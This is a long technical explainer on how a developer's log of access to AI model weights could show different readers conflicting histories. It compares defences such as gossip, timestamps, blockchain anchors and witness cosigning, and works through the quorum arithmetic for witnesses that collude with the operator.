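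The auditor could sign his message, but the director then needs his genuine public key. If she takes it from the company directory, the operator can substitute a key of its own. Some messaging services publish their users' keys in a transparency log to prevent this, but that log can fork as well. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026), in *Fortress*, describe this circular problem and show that it returns even if everybody starts with the right keys, because people replace their keys when they lose phones or reinstall software. When a user replaces her key, a server that carries every message can announce a false key to her contacts, give her false keys for them, and cut her off without anyone noticing. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that users need to communicate outside the server at least once for each key replacement.

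Their protocol, Fortress, comes close to that minimum. At regular intervals, the server sends every user a signed digest of the directory of public keys, together with whatever data all users should agree on, which could be a log's tree head. Each user signs the digest they received and asks the server to forward it to their contacts and their contacts' contacts, who compare it with their own. Two different digests that the server signed for the same interval are proof of misconduct that anyone can check. If an expected message doesn't arrive or its signature is wrong, the user checks directly with a contact, so the server cannot hide a conflict by dropping messages.

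A user who has lost her key meets one contact in person, for instance to scan a code on that contact's phone. Her other contacts accept her new key only once more than half of her circle has signed a digest that includes it. In older schemes, one person's signature is enough to vouch for another's key, so a single stolen key lets the server introduce any number of false ones. Requiring a majority avoids this weakness.

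Kucherenko and colleagues prove that either all users end up with the same data or at least one of them holds proof of the server's misconduct. They also prove that users cannot frame an honest server. The guarantee requires that:

- everybody is online in every interval, and the network of contacts never changes
- everybody starts with the correct keys for their contacts and their contacts' contacts
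- nobody replaces a key more than once in five intervals
- an attacker has stolen the keys of at most one user in any neighbourhood, and that user's device still runs the honest software
- nobody can intercept or impersonate the direct contacts.

The paper presents Fortress as a first demonstration that the approach is possible, and says that it is not ready for immediate deployment.

Elena Pagnin and her co-authors proposed a different answer in 2024 that uses no direct contact. Their protocol, Consistency-or-Die, picks a small random committee of users to endorse the server's current history. Each user privately computes, with a verifiable random function, whether they are on the committee, and can later prove the result to others. The server therefore doesn't know in advance whom it would have to deceive or corrupt. Pagnin's *Split-View protection in centralised transparency logs* describes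 the method as provably secure if an attacker has corrupted no more than a third of the active users.

That limit is meaningful only if the server cannot invent users. Kucherenko and colleagues object that the protocol relies on an outside identity provider to certify each participant, which brings back the trusted third party the protocol was meant to remove. The objection is especially strong in a company, because the developer's own staff directory is the obvious identity provider. An operator that adds ten fictitious readers to a dozen real ones controls about 45% of all readers, above the one-third limit.

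A small group of readers can satisfy the assumptions behind Fortress more easily than the users of a messaging service can. Directors and auditors already meet in person several times a year and could exchange public keys on paper at a board meeting. They could then send each other signed tree heads through the company's email. The operator could delete these messages but not forge them, and a missing message would prompt a phone call. They should not keep their signing keys on laptops that the developer manages.

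### Twelve readers compare heads

Suppose the weight-access log has twelve readers: five directors, two outside auditors, an inspector from a regulator and four members of the security team. The operator has shown a false history to the auditors and the inspector, and the true one to the other nine. Occasionally two readers happen to talk and compare their latest tree heads.

Of the 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs of readers, 3 × 9 + 9 × 3 = 54 have one reader on each side of the fork, so comparing the tree heads of a random pair exposes it with probability 54/132, or about 41%. The probability that five independent comparisons all fail to expose it is (78/132)^5, or about 7%. If the operator deceives only one reader, a single comparison exposes the fork with probability 22/132, and five all fail about 40% of the time.

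The readers can do much better by planning who talks to whom. If all twelve pair off at once, six comparisons include every reader.

| Readers shown the false history | Five random pairs all miss the fork | All twelve pair off and miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 9% |
| 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 2% | 2% |

When readers pair off to compare tree heads, they always discover the split view if the number of deceived readers is odd, because at least one of them must be paired with a reader who was not deceived. If the number is even, the deceived readers may all be paired with each other and miss it.

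Readers can remove chance by comparing tree heads in a fixed chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Eleven comparisons connect all twelve readers, and if there is a fork, at least two neighbours must hold different heads. One dishonest reader in the middle can defeat this by holding both heads and showing each neighbour the one that matches. If the twelfth reader also compares with the first, the chain becomes a ring, and the other eleven readers remain connected without the dishonest one. Twelve short exchanges a month therefore expose any fork among the honest readers, even if one of the twelve works for the forger.

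The comparisons are conclusive only if all the readers bring a head of the same size, so they should agree in advance on which head to compare, such as the last one of each month. They should also compare the whole root hash, which is 64 characters in the usual notation. Reading out only the first eight over the phone is unsafe, because an operator may be able to vary a harmless detail in both the true and the false entry, such as the fraction of a second in a timestamp. The operator then needs only about 65,000 versions of each entry to have a good chance of finding two trees whose root hashes begin with the same eight characters.

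Readers could also check the operator without talking to each other. Fasllija's *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems* describes a method in which a reader requests the tree head twice, once under her own name and once through a service that hides her identity. A developer could support this by publishing its latest head on a web page that requires no login. The page can show only one history to anonymous visitors, so readers on one side of a fork would see a head that conflicts with their own.

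Gossip works in practice where one company supplies the software at both ends. Fasllija reports that Apple's Messages app puts hashes from Apple's log of public keys inside the encrypted part of a small share of messages, and the recipient's device checks that they match its own. Apple's servers deliver these messages but cannot read or alter the hashes. A developer's board could do something similar if its members already used an encrypted messaging app that the developer doesn't run and had a standing reminder to post the monthly tree head there.

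### Timestamps

Publishing tree heads lets readers compare them without having to find one another. The simplest service for this is a timestamping authority, which receives a hash, adds the time and signs the two together. The stamp proves that the hash existed by that time. The authority learns nothing about the data behind the hash, so a developer can send it the tree heads of a confidential log.

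A timestamp does not rule out a fork, because the timestamping authority will sign a hash from each history without connecting the two. The operator can then give one stamped head to the auditor and the other to the security team. An authority that remembered each log's last head and required a consistency proof before stamping the next would be acting as a witness.

Timestamps still restrict a dishonest operator. An operator might run an honest log until June, learn then that the weights were stolen in March, and decide to show the auditor a cleaned-up history. If the auditor expects a timestamp for every day since January, the operator would need March timestamps for a tree it has just invented. To hide the theft, it would have had to fork the log in March, when its leaders may not have known about the theft.

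Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes this kind of anchoring for logs of what AI agents do. Mandato is a program that sits between an agent and its tools, blocks unauthorised actions and records each decision in a hash chain. It has the chain's latest state timestamped at intervals, and Racioppi plans to move to qualified timestamps, which carry a legal presumption of integrity under EU law. Racioppi says that an auditor could then verify the log's completeness and integrity without trusting the operator. This claim holds for later changes to a log that the auditor has already seen, but an operator running two chains could obtain valid timestamps for both. Racioppi acknowledges that timestamps do not prevent an operator from suppressing records before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or cosigning, but reports no measurements.

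### Blockchains

An anchor can exclude a fork only if it has exactly one place for each state of the log. A newspaper notice works if all readers know which newspaper to read and on which day. A public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain, does not automatically meet this condition, because an operator can post the heads of both trees on the same blockchain and tell each reader about only one.

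Catena, which Alin Tomescu and Srinivas Devadas published in 2017, prevents split views with Bitcoin's rule against double spending. A Bitcoin transaction spends the output of an earlier one, and the network accepts only one transaction that spends any given output, so people can't pay two shops with the same coin.

1. The operator makes a first transaction and tells every reader which one it is.
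2. To publish a tree head, it makes a new transaction that spends the output of the previous one and contains the tree head's hash.
3. A reader follows the chain from the first transaction and takes the hash at the end as the log's latest state.

The operator could show two readers different heads only by spending the same output twice, which would mean rewriting part of Bitcoin's history. That would take a large share of the entire network's computing power. Readers can do their checks without a full copy of the blockchain. They download the 80-byte header of each block, about 4 MB a year, and a proof of about 600 bytes for each tree head. They should also wait until several more blocks have followed the one that holds the tree head. A common rule is six blocks, which take about an hour.

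Recent proposals for AI agents use Ethereum, a blockchain that can run small programs called contracts. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) groups an agent's actions into batches and stores a 32-byte hash for each batch in a contract, under the recorder's identity and the batch number. If two hashes have the same number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

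In a test that tampered with logs of 10,000 invented actions at ten positions, the system detected none of the ten forks using hash chains and trees alone, but it detected all ten with anchoring and raised no false alarms. This result follows almost directly from the design, since the test recorded the original branch on the blockchain and then compared the forked branch with it.

Over 100 transactions on a test network, each anchor used 91,800 units of gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured about 91,500 for a similar record in *BVI*, a system for verifying who is making a phone call. At the prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, anchoring 100,000 actions in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its accounts there. Anchoring a weight-access log every hour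 would cost about $60,000 a year on Ethereum or $20 on the cheaper network. Many of these cheaper networks rely on one company's server to order transactions, so an outage of that server delays the anchors.

Regular anchors also expose a frozen view. If the blockchain shows a new hash every hour and the director's copy of the log stopped growing on Monday, she knows the operator is withholding something. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that an operator may deliberately delay its anchors, so somebody has to watch for gaps. The blockchain stores only hashes and cannot make the operator hand over the entries behind them.

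Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a public blockchain worthwhile when the parties have not already agreed on a neutral intermediary. If they have, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler, according to the same paper. Even with a blockchain, the readers must agree on where to look. An operator could set up two Ethereum contracts, or two first transactions in Catena, and direct the auditor to one and the security team to the other. Each reader would then find a complete and regular series of anchors that matched the history they had been shown. The developer should therefore put the address in a document that all readers already share, such as the auditor's contract or the minutes of a board meeting.

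## How does a witness stop a split view before it reaches a reader?

A witness stops a split view by signing only one of the two histories. It adds its signature, called a cosignature, to a new tree head only if that head extends the last one it signed. If readers reject every head that lacks the cosignature, the operator cannot get them to accept the other history.

### The first full design

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes witness cosigning for any organisation whose signed statements other people rely on, such as a certificate authority, a timestamping service or a log operator. The organisation publishes a list of witnesses with their public keys. Before it issues a statement, it sends the statement to the witnesses. They make whatever checks they can and sign, and the organisation attaches their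 signatures to its own. Readers accept the statement only if enough witnesses, for example half of them, have signed it.

An attacker who has stolen the organisation's key must either steal enough witnesses' keys as well or submit the false statement to honest witnesses and risk exposure. Because readers can check the signatures without contacting anyone, the design protects even a person whose entire internet connection the attacker controls, which gossip can't do.

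Separate signatures from 8,192 witnesses, at 64 bytes each, would take up 524 KB. The CoSi protocol combines them into one. It uses Schnorr signatures, in which a signer with the secret key x has the public key X = G^x, where G is a public constant. Nobody has a practical way to compute x from X. The witnesses sign a statement S as follows.

1. The organisation announces a new round.
2. Each witness i picks a random secret v_i and sends back V_i = G^(v_i). The product of all these values is V.
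3. The organisation hashes V together with S to get a number c, and sends c and S to the witnesses.
4. Each witness replies with r_i = v_i − c·x_i. The sum of all these values is r.

The combined signature is the pair (c, r). A reader multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X, computes G^r · X^c, and hashes the result together with S. If the witnesses signed, the terms with their secret keys cancel out, so G^r · X^c equals V and the hash equals c.

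CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree, and each one combines the values from those below it and passes on the result, so no single computer has to process thousands of messages. The signature also records which witnesses were absent, so a reader can leave out their keys and judge whether enough witnesses signed.

The team tested CoSi with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, with a round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds between witnesses. With 8,192 witnesses, a signature took slightly over two seconds on average. Collecting separate signatures was faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The team also changed Google's Certificate Transparency log server to attach a combined signature to each tree head, which took about 315 lines of code and less than one person-week.

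CoSi's method of combining signatures later proved unsafe. *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues, 2018), co-written by CoSi designer Bryan Ford, reported serious security problems in CoSi and several similar schemes. *MuSig2* (Nick, Ruffing and Seurin) describes the schemes as insecure when signers take part in several signing sessions at once. Witnesses who sign separately avoid this problem, and a weight-access log with five witnesses would need only 320 bytes for their signatures.

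Syta and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. The organisation has to contact its witnesses before it issues a statement, so cosigning suits statements it can sign in periodic batches, as logs do. The group of witnesses also can't be open to everyone, because an attacker could enrol enough fake witnesses to reach the required number. Anyone can take part in gossip, so the team saw gossip and cosigning as complementary.

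### Witnesses that work independently

Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, a paper written mostly at Google, did not need thousands of witnesses. That allowed them to remove all communication between witnesses. Each one deals only with the log's operator and with readers. When the operator has a new head:

1. It sends the head to every witness.
2. A witness that is online checks the operator's signature and replies with the newest head it holds.
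3. The operator sends a consistency proof between the two heads.
4. If the proof holds, the witness stores the new head. If it fails, the witness can send both heads and the proof to an auditor.

A reader who wants the latest head asks the witnesses for their recent heads, and each witness signs the ones it sends. The reader accepts any head that enough witnesses have signed and keeps the newest. Because readers count the signatures themselves, they can set different rules for which signatures they require. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that Google's Chrome browser might require a signature from a witness run by Google.

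They define a split-view attack as a game. The attacker wins if one reader has checked that an entry is in the log and another reader accepts a head of the same or a larger size that commits to a list without that entry. They prove that an attacker has no practical chance of winning against readers who use the same set of witnesses, as long as the hash function is sound and not too many witnesses are dishonest. The proof also assumes that one honest reader keeps a full copy of the entries, as the developer's security team might.

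The proof works because any two large enough groups of witnesses overlap. Suppose there are four witnesses, at most one is dishonest, and readers require three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least two witnesses, so at least one honest witness belongs to both. An honest witness never signs two conflicting heads, so conflicting heads cannot both get three signatures. The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. The proof does not cover changes to the set of witnesses.

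Independent witnesses are also fast. Checking a consistency proof took about 6 microseconds and signing a head took about 90 microseconds, so the network accounted for nearly all of the delay. In a simulation with 25 witnesses that were online 99% of the time, a new head collected the required 15 cosignatures in about half a second. When the witnesses were online 90% of the time and the head needed 16 cosignatures, it took about three seconds because the operator had to repeat its request.

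### What the operator sends and what the witness checks

The current specifications come from C2SP, the Community Cryptography Specification Project. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* has the operator, rather than readers, collect the cosignatures and attach them to the head before publishing it. A reader can then check a head and an inclusion proof offline.

The operator makes one kind of request, called add-checkpoint. For the weight-access log's growth from 1,000 to 1,001 entries, it would look like this:

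```
old 1000
(seven hashes, one per line: the consistency proof)

weight-log.example
1001
(root hash)

— weight-log.example (operator's signature)
```

The first line gives the size of the last head that this witness cosigned. After the proof comes the new signed head. The witness has a list of the logs it serves and their public keys, and for each log it needs to remember only the latest head it cosigned. It refuses a request in any of these cases:

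| What the witness finds | Reply | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know a log of this name | 404 Not Found | Nobody has registered the log with this witness |
| No signature on the head matches a key it trusts for the log | 403 Forbidden | The operator has changed its key, or somebody else made the head |
| The old size is larger than the new size | 400 Bad Request | A software error, or an attempt to shorten the log |
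| The old size is not the size it has on record | 409 Conflict, with the size on record | An earlier reply got lost, or the operator wants to go back to an earlier head |
| The consistency proof fails | 422 Unprocessable Entity | The new tree doesn't extend the old one, or the proof is faulty |
| The sizes are equal but the root hashes differ | 409 Conflict | Somebody has signed two histories with the operator's key |

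Some refusals are routine. If the witness cosigns the head of size 1,001 but its reply gets lost, the operator retries with "old 1000" and receives a 409 reply containing 1001. The operator then resends the same head with "old 1001" and no proof, and receives the cosignature.

If a request passes every check, the witness stores the new head before replying with the cosignature. If the witness replied first and crashed before storing the head, it would restart with the old one on record and could cosign a conflicting head.

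The witness must also compare the old size and store the new head in one step that no other request can interrupt. Suppose it has recorded size 1,000 and two requests arrive together, one for size 1,001 and one for 1,040.

1. The witness checks the request for 1,001 against its record of 1,000, and it passes.
2. It checks the request for 1,040 against the same record, and that passes too.
3. It stores the head of size 1,040 and cosigns it.
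4. It stores the head of size 1,001 and cosigns it.

The witness's stored head no longer covers 39 entries that it had already cosigned. The operator can submit a different version of them, and the witness will accept it as an extension of the head at 1,001. A dishonest operator could exploit the same flaw more directly by sending the true and false heads of size 1,001 at the same time, since both extend the first 1,000 entries.

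### The forked log meets an honest witness

In the earlier example, entry 1,001 records an unauthorised copy of the weights in the tree meant for the security team, and a routine backup in the tree meant for the auditor. Suppose both readers now require a cosignature from the same honest witness, which last cosigned the log at size 1,000.

The operator submits the head of the true tree first. The seven-hash proof is valid, so the witness stores and cosigns the head, and the security team accepts it. The operator now needs a cosignature on the false tree for the auditor and can request one in three ways.

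- It can state the old size as 1,000 again. The witness has 1,001 on record and refuses.
- It can state the old size as 1,001 and submit the false head of that size. The root hashes differ, and the witness refuses.
- It can let the false tree grow to 1,040 entries and submit that head with an old size of 1,001. No valid consistency proof connects the two trees, so the witness refuses.

The false head of size 1,001 also gives the witness conclusive evidence of a split view. The one of size 1,040 does not, and under gossip the operator could blame a technical fault for the missing proof. That excuse doesn't help when there is a witness, because the witness doesn't have to prove misconduct, and the auditor has no head he can accept until the operator supplies a valid proof.

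The witness can't tell which of the two trees is true. If the operator submits the false tree first, the witness cosigns it and refuses the true one. The operator must then show the false tree to the security team as well, and the team may know from other records that no backup ran that night.

A witness also protects against an intruder who steals the operator's key. In the earlier example, an intruder rolled the log back from 1,200 entries to 1,000 and removed the evidence, which worked if no reader had looked in the meantime. A witness that cosigns every hour checks the log every hour, so it refuses the shortened log and any regrown version without the missing entry. An intruder with the key might instead submit a false head before the operator submits the real one. The witness would accept the false head but refuse the operator's next one, and the operator would learn that somebody else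 was using its key.

This protection depends on two things the witness can't control. First, readers must insist on the cosignature and agree on the log's name, because the witness keeps a separate record for each name. If the developer registered two logs with the witness and gave each reader the name of only one, the witness would cosign both. Second, the developer should register the log while it is still empty, because the witness has nothing to compare the first head with and accepts it without proof.

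### What a cosignature claims

The companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, defines two types of cosignature. One uses Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, and the other uses ML-DSA-44, a newer scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In an Ed25519 cosignature, the witness states that, at the given time, the largest consistent tree it has seen for the named log has the given root hash. In an ML-DSA-44 cosignature, the witness states that the tree is consistent with every other version of the log it has seen. If the ML-DSA-44 cosignature includes a time, the witness also states that this was the largest such tree at that time. The witness protocol requires the time in both types.

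A witness's cosignature covers only what that witness has seen. If readers accept a cosignature from either of two witnesses, the operator can send the true tree to one and the false tree to the other, and both witnesses' claims will be true. Readers therefore have to require enough cosignatures to make this impossible.

The claim is also limited to the log's name, size and root hash. An operator may add other lines to a head, but the witness does not vouch for them. A developer could therefore add "no incidents this month" to the head it gives the director and leave it off the auditor's, and the same witness would cosign both. ML-DSA-44 cosignatures exclude these lines from the signed message. The developer should put anything readers rely on in a log entry, which the root hash covers.

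The specification recommends ML-DSA-44 for new systems. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes and an Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, and each comes with an 8-byte timestamp. The extra size matters little for a private log. If the operator publishes one head an hour, one witness's ML-DSA-44 cosignatures take up about 21 MB a year, compared with 0.6 MB for Ed25519.

### How the timestamp exposes an old head

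A witness does not stop an operator from showing one reader an old head. Sigsum's *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes this attack on the project's own design for public logs. The witnesses cosign a series of heads, but the log gives a monitor only the first few. The attacker then adds a malicious entry, and the victim accepts it because it is in a properly cosigned head. The monitor doesn't see the entry until much later, if at all. Every head is genuine and consistent with the others, so nobody can prove afterwards that the log or a witness misbehaved.

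In the weight-access log, the storage system might release the weights against the cosigned head of size 1,001 while the auditor still has the cosigned head of size 1,000. The timestamp on each cosignature limits how long this can last, because the witness will not cosign size 1,000 again once it has cosigned size 1,001. If the witness stored the larger head at 10:00 on Wednesday, the auditor's head has an earlier timestamp. An auditor who rejects any cosignature more than a day old will therefore, by 10:00 on Thursday, either see the entry or know that the operator is withholding something.

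An honest operator can always meet this requirement, even when the log has no new entries. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring*, a service for testing witnesses, submits an unchanged head with one entry and checks that the witness returns a fresh signature. A log's operator can likewise resubmit an unchanged head every hour to get a fresh signature.

Not every cosigning design lets a reader check that the tree head is current. In *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026), a cosigner signs only if the tree has grown, and its signature covers the root hash and the size but not the time. The signature therefore rules out a rewritten history but not an outdated head.

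In Sigsum's first design, witnesses enforced freshness by fetching new heads at least once a minute and refusing any that were more than five minutes old, so a cosigned head could take five to ten minutes to appear. The weight-access log's storage system might be able to make a backup program wait that long, but probably not a service that needs to reload the weights after a crash. In the C2SP protocol, the operator asks for cosignatures as soon as it has signed a head, so the wait depends mainly on how quickly the witnesses reply.

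A fresh timestamp doesn't show that the operator has submitted every entry. If the operator withholds entry 1,001 from the witness, it can keep obtaining new timestamps for size 1,000 indefinitely. Readers can guard against this by requiring regular entries, and the storage system can refuse to release the weights until the corresponding entry is in a cosigned head. The C2SP protocol leaves part of the problem open. It notes that monitors may need more cosignatures than other readers, or a way to obtain heads directly from witnesses, but does not yet settle on a method.

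### What a witness leaves to others

A witness that follows the C2SP protocol receives the log's name, its size and some hashes, but no entries. It vouches only that the log has grown without changing earlier entries. It will therefore cosign the log even if the developer records the theft as a routine backup in the only tree it keeps, or if nobody records the theft at all.

Syta and colleagues had hoped that witnesses would do more, and suggested that they could check whether a timestamp was plausible or rebuild software from its source code before signing it. Because such checks can be slow, they proposed that the organisation could ask its witnesses for two collective signatures at the same time, one confirming that they had seen a statement and one confirming that they had checked it. A witness that could not finish checking in time would contribute only to the first.

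Under the C2SP rules, a cosigner may also make other claims, for example that it holds a full copy of the log. The signature doesn't show these claims, so whoever sets the readers' rules has to know in advance what a signature from each key asserts. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard for web certificates, likewise defines a cosigner as a service that asserts that a log is operating correctly and may assert other properties of its entries.

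The C2SP protocol doesn't require a witness to tell anybody when a consistency proof fails. The witness can keep a record of the request, since it may be evidence of misconduct, but doesn't have to. If the witness says nothing, the auditor will notice only that cosigned heads have stopped arriving. The developer's agreement with each witness should therefore require the witness to save every refused head that has a valid signature from the operator and to send a copy to the readers the same day.

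## How many witnesses are enough, and what if some are dishonest?

A log has enough witnesses when the operator cannot collect the required cosignatures for two conflicting histories. A single honest witness is enough if every reader requires its cosignature, but then the log stops whenever that witness is offline, and the protection ends if the witness becomes dishonest. Readers can instead name several witnesses and require cosignatures from a minimum number of them, called a quorum.

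### The counting rule

Suppose readers name n witnesses and require k cosignatures, and f of the witnesses collude with the operator. An honest witness cosigns only one of two conflicting histories, while a colluder cosigns both. The honest witnesses supply at most n − f cosignatures between them and the colluders supply 2f, so the operator can collect at most n + f. It needs k for each history. A split view is therefore impossible if

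**2k > n + f**

The log keeps working as long as at least k witnesses answer.

Consider a quorum of 3 of 5, with witnesses A to E, where E colludes. The operator needs six cosignatures and can collect exactly six:

| History | Cosigned by |
|---|---|
| True tree, shown to the security team | A, B, E |
| False tree, shown to the auditor | C, D, E |

The four honest witnesses have followed every rule. A and B have seen only the true tree, and C and D only the false one.

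With a quorum of 4 of 5, the operator needs eight cosignatures to support two conflicting views. Each colluding witness signs both views, so one colluder brings the total available to six and two bring it to seven. The attack therefore fails with two colluders and succeeds with three. A quorum of 5 of 7 requires ten cosignatures. Two colluders bring the total to nine, so this attack also needs three.

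| Quorum | Colluders it withstands | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 of 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 4 | 1 |

Raising the quorum by one protects against two more colluding witnesses but allows one fewer to be absent. A bare majority withstands one colluder if the number of witnesses is even, and none if it is odd. Half the witnesses is too few for a log even if all of them are honest, because the operator can send a different history to each half. Syta and colleagues gave half as an example, but for signed statements in general.

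The same count shows how many witnesses a split view would expose. Two quorums of k drawn from n witnesses share at least 2k − n members, all of whom have signed both histories. With a 4-of-5 quorum, two conflicting heads of the same size would be evidence against at least three named witnesses. Valsorda, in *Modern Transparency Logs*, calls witnesses "reputational units", and on this measure at least three would lose their reputations in a successful split.

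### Witnesses that refuse to sign

A dishonest witness can also refuse to sign anything. Möller, writing on the Sigsum project's mailing list, assumes that dishonest witnesses may do either. The log can keep running without them only if the quorum is no larger than the number of honest witnesses, so k ≤ n − f. Together with the first rule, this gives 2(n − f) > n + f, or n > 3f. The smallest panel that withstands f dishonest witnesses therefore has 3f + 1 members and a quorum of 2f + 1, or 3 of 4 for one dishonest witness and 5 of 7 for two.

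The same bound appears in Byzantine agreement, where a group of computers must agree even though some may send contradictory messages. In both cases, any two quorums must share an honest member, and the honest members must be able to form a quorum by themselves.

Möller calculated the smallest safe quorum for panels of one to ten witnesses:

| Witnesses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
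| Smallest quorum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

A panel needs at least four members before any of them can be absent. A 5-of-8 policy withstands only one dishonest witness. If two are dishonest, they can join three honest witnesses on each side of a split, giving both sides the required five. Möller also warns that such a policy is easily misread as safe whenever five witnesses are honest.

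The 3f + 1 bound is larger than the weight-access log needs. Colluders work for the operator, which wants cosignatures and can stop the log without their help, so witnesses that fail to sign are more likely to be hostile to the operator or offline. If f witnesses collude and h others don't answer, the two conditions are 2k > n + f and k ≤ n − h, so the panel needs more than f + 2h members. Five witnesses can therefore tolerate two colluders and one witness that doesn't answer.

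Suppose the readers require signatures from 4 of 5 witnesses, and the developer has influence over A and B, who will sign any head it sends them. Each head still needs signatures from two of the three outsiders, C, D and E. Two conflicting histories would need four outside signatures, so at least one outsider would have to sign both.

Day-to-day availability therefore depends on the outsiders, of whom only one can be absent. If each is online 99% of the time and their failures are unrelated, at least two are online 99.97% of the time, and the log lacks a quorum for under three hours a year. If each is online 90% of the time, the log lacks a quorum for about ten days a year. A developer whose storage system releases weights only against a cosigned head can't release them during these outages, and may ask readers to accept 3 of 5 cosignatures instead. Each history would then need only one outsider,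 so the operator could send the true tree to C and the false one to D.

A and B could also stop cosigning at the operator's request. The outsiders can supply only three cosignatures, too few for a quorum, so the operator could freeze the auditor's view of the log and blame the witnesses. The readers should treat a missing quorum as the operator's failure, whatever the explanation.

### Counting organisations instead of keys

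The number f includes every witness that one party could control, mislead or break. Five keys on five servers count as one witness if the same administrator can reach them all. Suppose the weight-access log has these five witnesses, each with a different employer:

| Witness | Host | Software | Country | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cloud X | Program P | United States | The developer |
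| B | Cloud X | Program P | United Kingdom | Foundation Y |
| C | Cloud X | Program Q | United States | The developer |
| D | Own server | Program Q | Sweden | Foundation Y |
| E | Own server | Program P | Canada | Its members |

A quorum of 4 of 5 withstands two colluders. The developer could pressure A and C by threatening to stop paying them, and an American court could give orders to the same two, but neither would be enough to defeat the quorum. However, an intruder who took over Cloud X could copy the keys of A, B and C, and three keys are enough for a split view. If the developer itself sells cloud computing, as Google does, and hosts those witnesses, it may be able to copy their keys without breaking in.

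Relying on Program P is just as dangerous. The witness protocol requires each witness to check and store heads in one step. If Program P failed to do this, an operator could send A, B and E both histories at the same moment and get cosignatures on each. Moving B to another host solves the first problem, but switching it to Program Q doesn't solve the second. With only two programs, at least three of the five witnesses always run the same one, so the panel needs a third program.

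The risks can also combine. The developer already has influence over A and C, so the theft of one more witness's key would give it enough cosignatures for a split view.

Real witnesses share dependencies like these. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first policy for production use, which names three witnesses. They are run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, which all have the same parent company. Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. Glasklar and Mullvad also operate the policy's two logs, so each log's operator runs one of the three witnesses. Dahlberg (2025) told a prospective user that it would take a while to develop a good choice of independent witnesses with reliable long-term backing.

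Witnesses may also depend on the same configuration. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test witness that updates its list of logs every 15 minutes from lists kept by witness-network.org. If several witnesses relied on the same list, an error that removed the weight-access log from it could make them all refuse the log within minutes.

### Grouping witnesses in a policy

Readers set their requirements in a trust policy, a file their software consults whenever it checks a head. A Sigsum policy lists logs, witnesses and groups of witnesses, and its final line names the group whose rule must be met. A group's rule can be "all", "any" or a number, and a group can contain other groups.

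Suppose the weight-access log has seven witness servers, three of which belong to one company, called North here. A quorum of 5 of 7 is unsafe because North alone counts as three colluders. The readers can group North's servers so that they have one vote:

```
log      (public key)  https://weight-log.example
witness  north-1  (public key)
witness  north-2  (public key)
witness  north-3  (public key)
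witness  b        (public key)
witness  c        (public key)
witness  d        (public key)
witness  e        (public key)

group    north           2  north-1 north-2 north-3
group    weight-readers  4  north b c d e
quorum   weight-readers
```

This policy requires four of five organisations, so it withstands any two of them. North can still lose one server without losing its vote.

The number of servers needed to cast a group's vote also matters. If any one of North's servers could cast its vote, the log's operator could send the true tree to north-1 and the false tree to north-2. Both servers would be honest, but North's vote would count for both histories. Letting any one server vote is safe only if the servers share one record of the last head. Google runs a test witness that receives requests in several regions but keeps its data in one regional database.

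Sigstore, a project for signing software, has considered a similar two-level design. A contributor, haydentherapper, proposed one quorum among witnesses in the same trust domain and another across the domains. One intended use is to accept any witness from a set that a single organisation runs in several regions. Those witnesses would need a shared record for the same reason.

Nested groups can also hide a weak rule. Giulio, who was building a browser extension that checks Sigsum proofs, sketched a policy that accepts either of two alternatives:

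- the signature of a single witness, Z1
- signatures from two of the three X witnesses and any one of the three Y witnesses

The sketch was meant to show a file format, and anyone who adopted it as a policy would get no protection against a split view. Even if every witness is honest, the operator could send one history to Z1 and the other to the X and Y witnesses. A reader can test a policy by trying to satisfy it twice, using each honest witness at most once and each suspect witness up to twice.

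### When readers have different policies

The counting rule applies when all readers use the same policy. If one reader requires k₁ of the n witnesses and another requires k₂, the operator cannot show them conflicting histories as long as k₁ + k₂ > n + f. The storage system could therefore accept 3 of 5, so that it can keep releasing weights during an outage, while the auditor requires all five. Their thresholds add up to eight, so the operator could not show them conflicting histories even if two witnesses colluded. Two readers who both accept 3 of 5 could still be shown conflicting histories if one witness colluded.

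This is one reason *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* suggests that monitors may need more cosignatures than other readers. The operator can release the weights as soon as three cosignatures arrive, then collect the other two in the background for the auditor. The auditor has to wait if one witness is down, but can tolerate a longer delay than a service that needs to restart.

Readers who name different witnesses lose much more protection. Suppose the storage system requires 4 of A, B, C, D and E, and the auditor requires 4 of C, D, E, F and G. Each policy alone withstands two colluding witnesses, but one is enough to show these two readers different trees. If D colludes, the operator can get A, B, C and D to sign the true tree and D, E, F and G to sign the false one. Möller (2022) pointed out that if the two sets have no witnesses in common, the log can show each set a different tree without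 anybody noticing.

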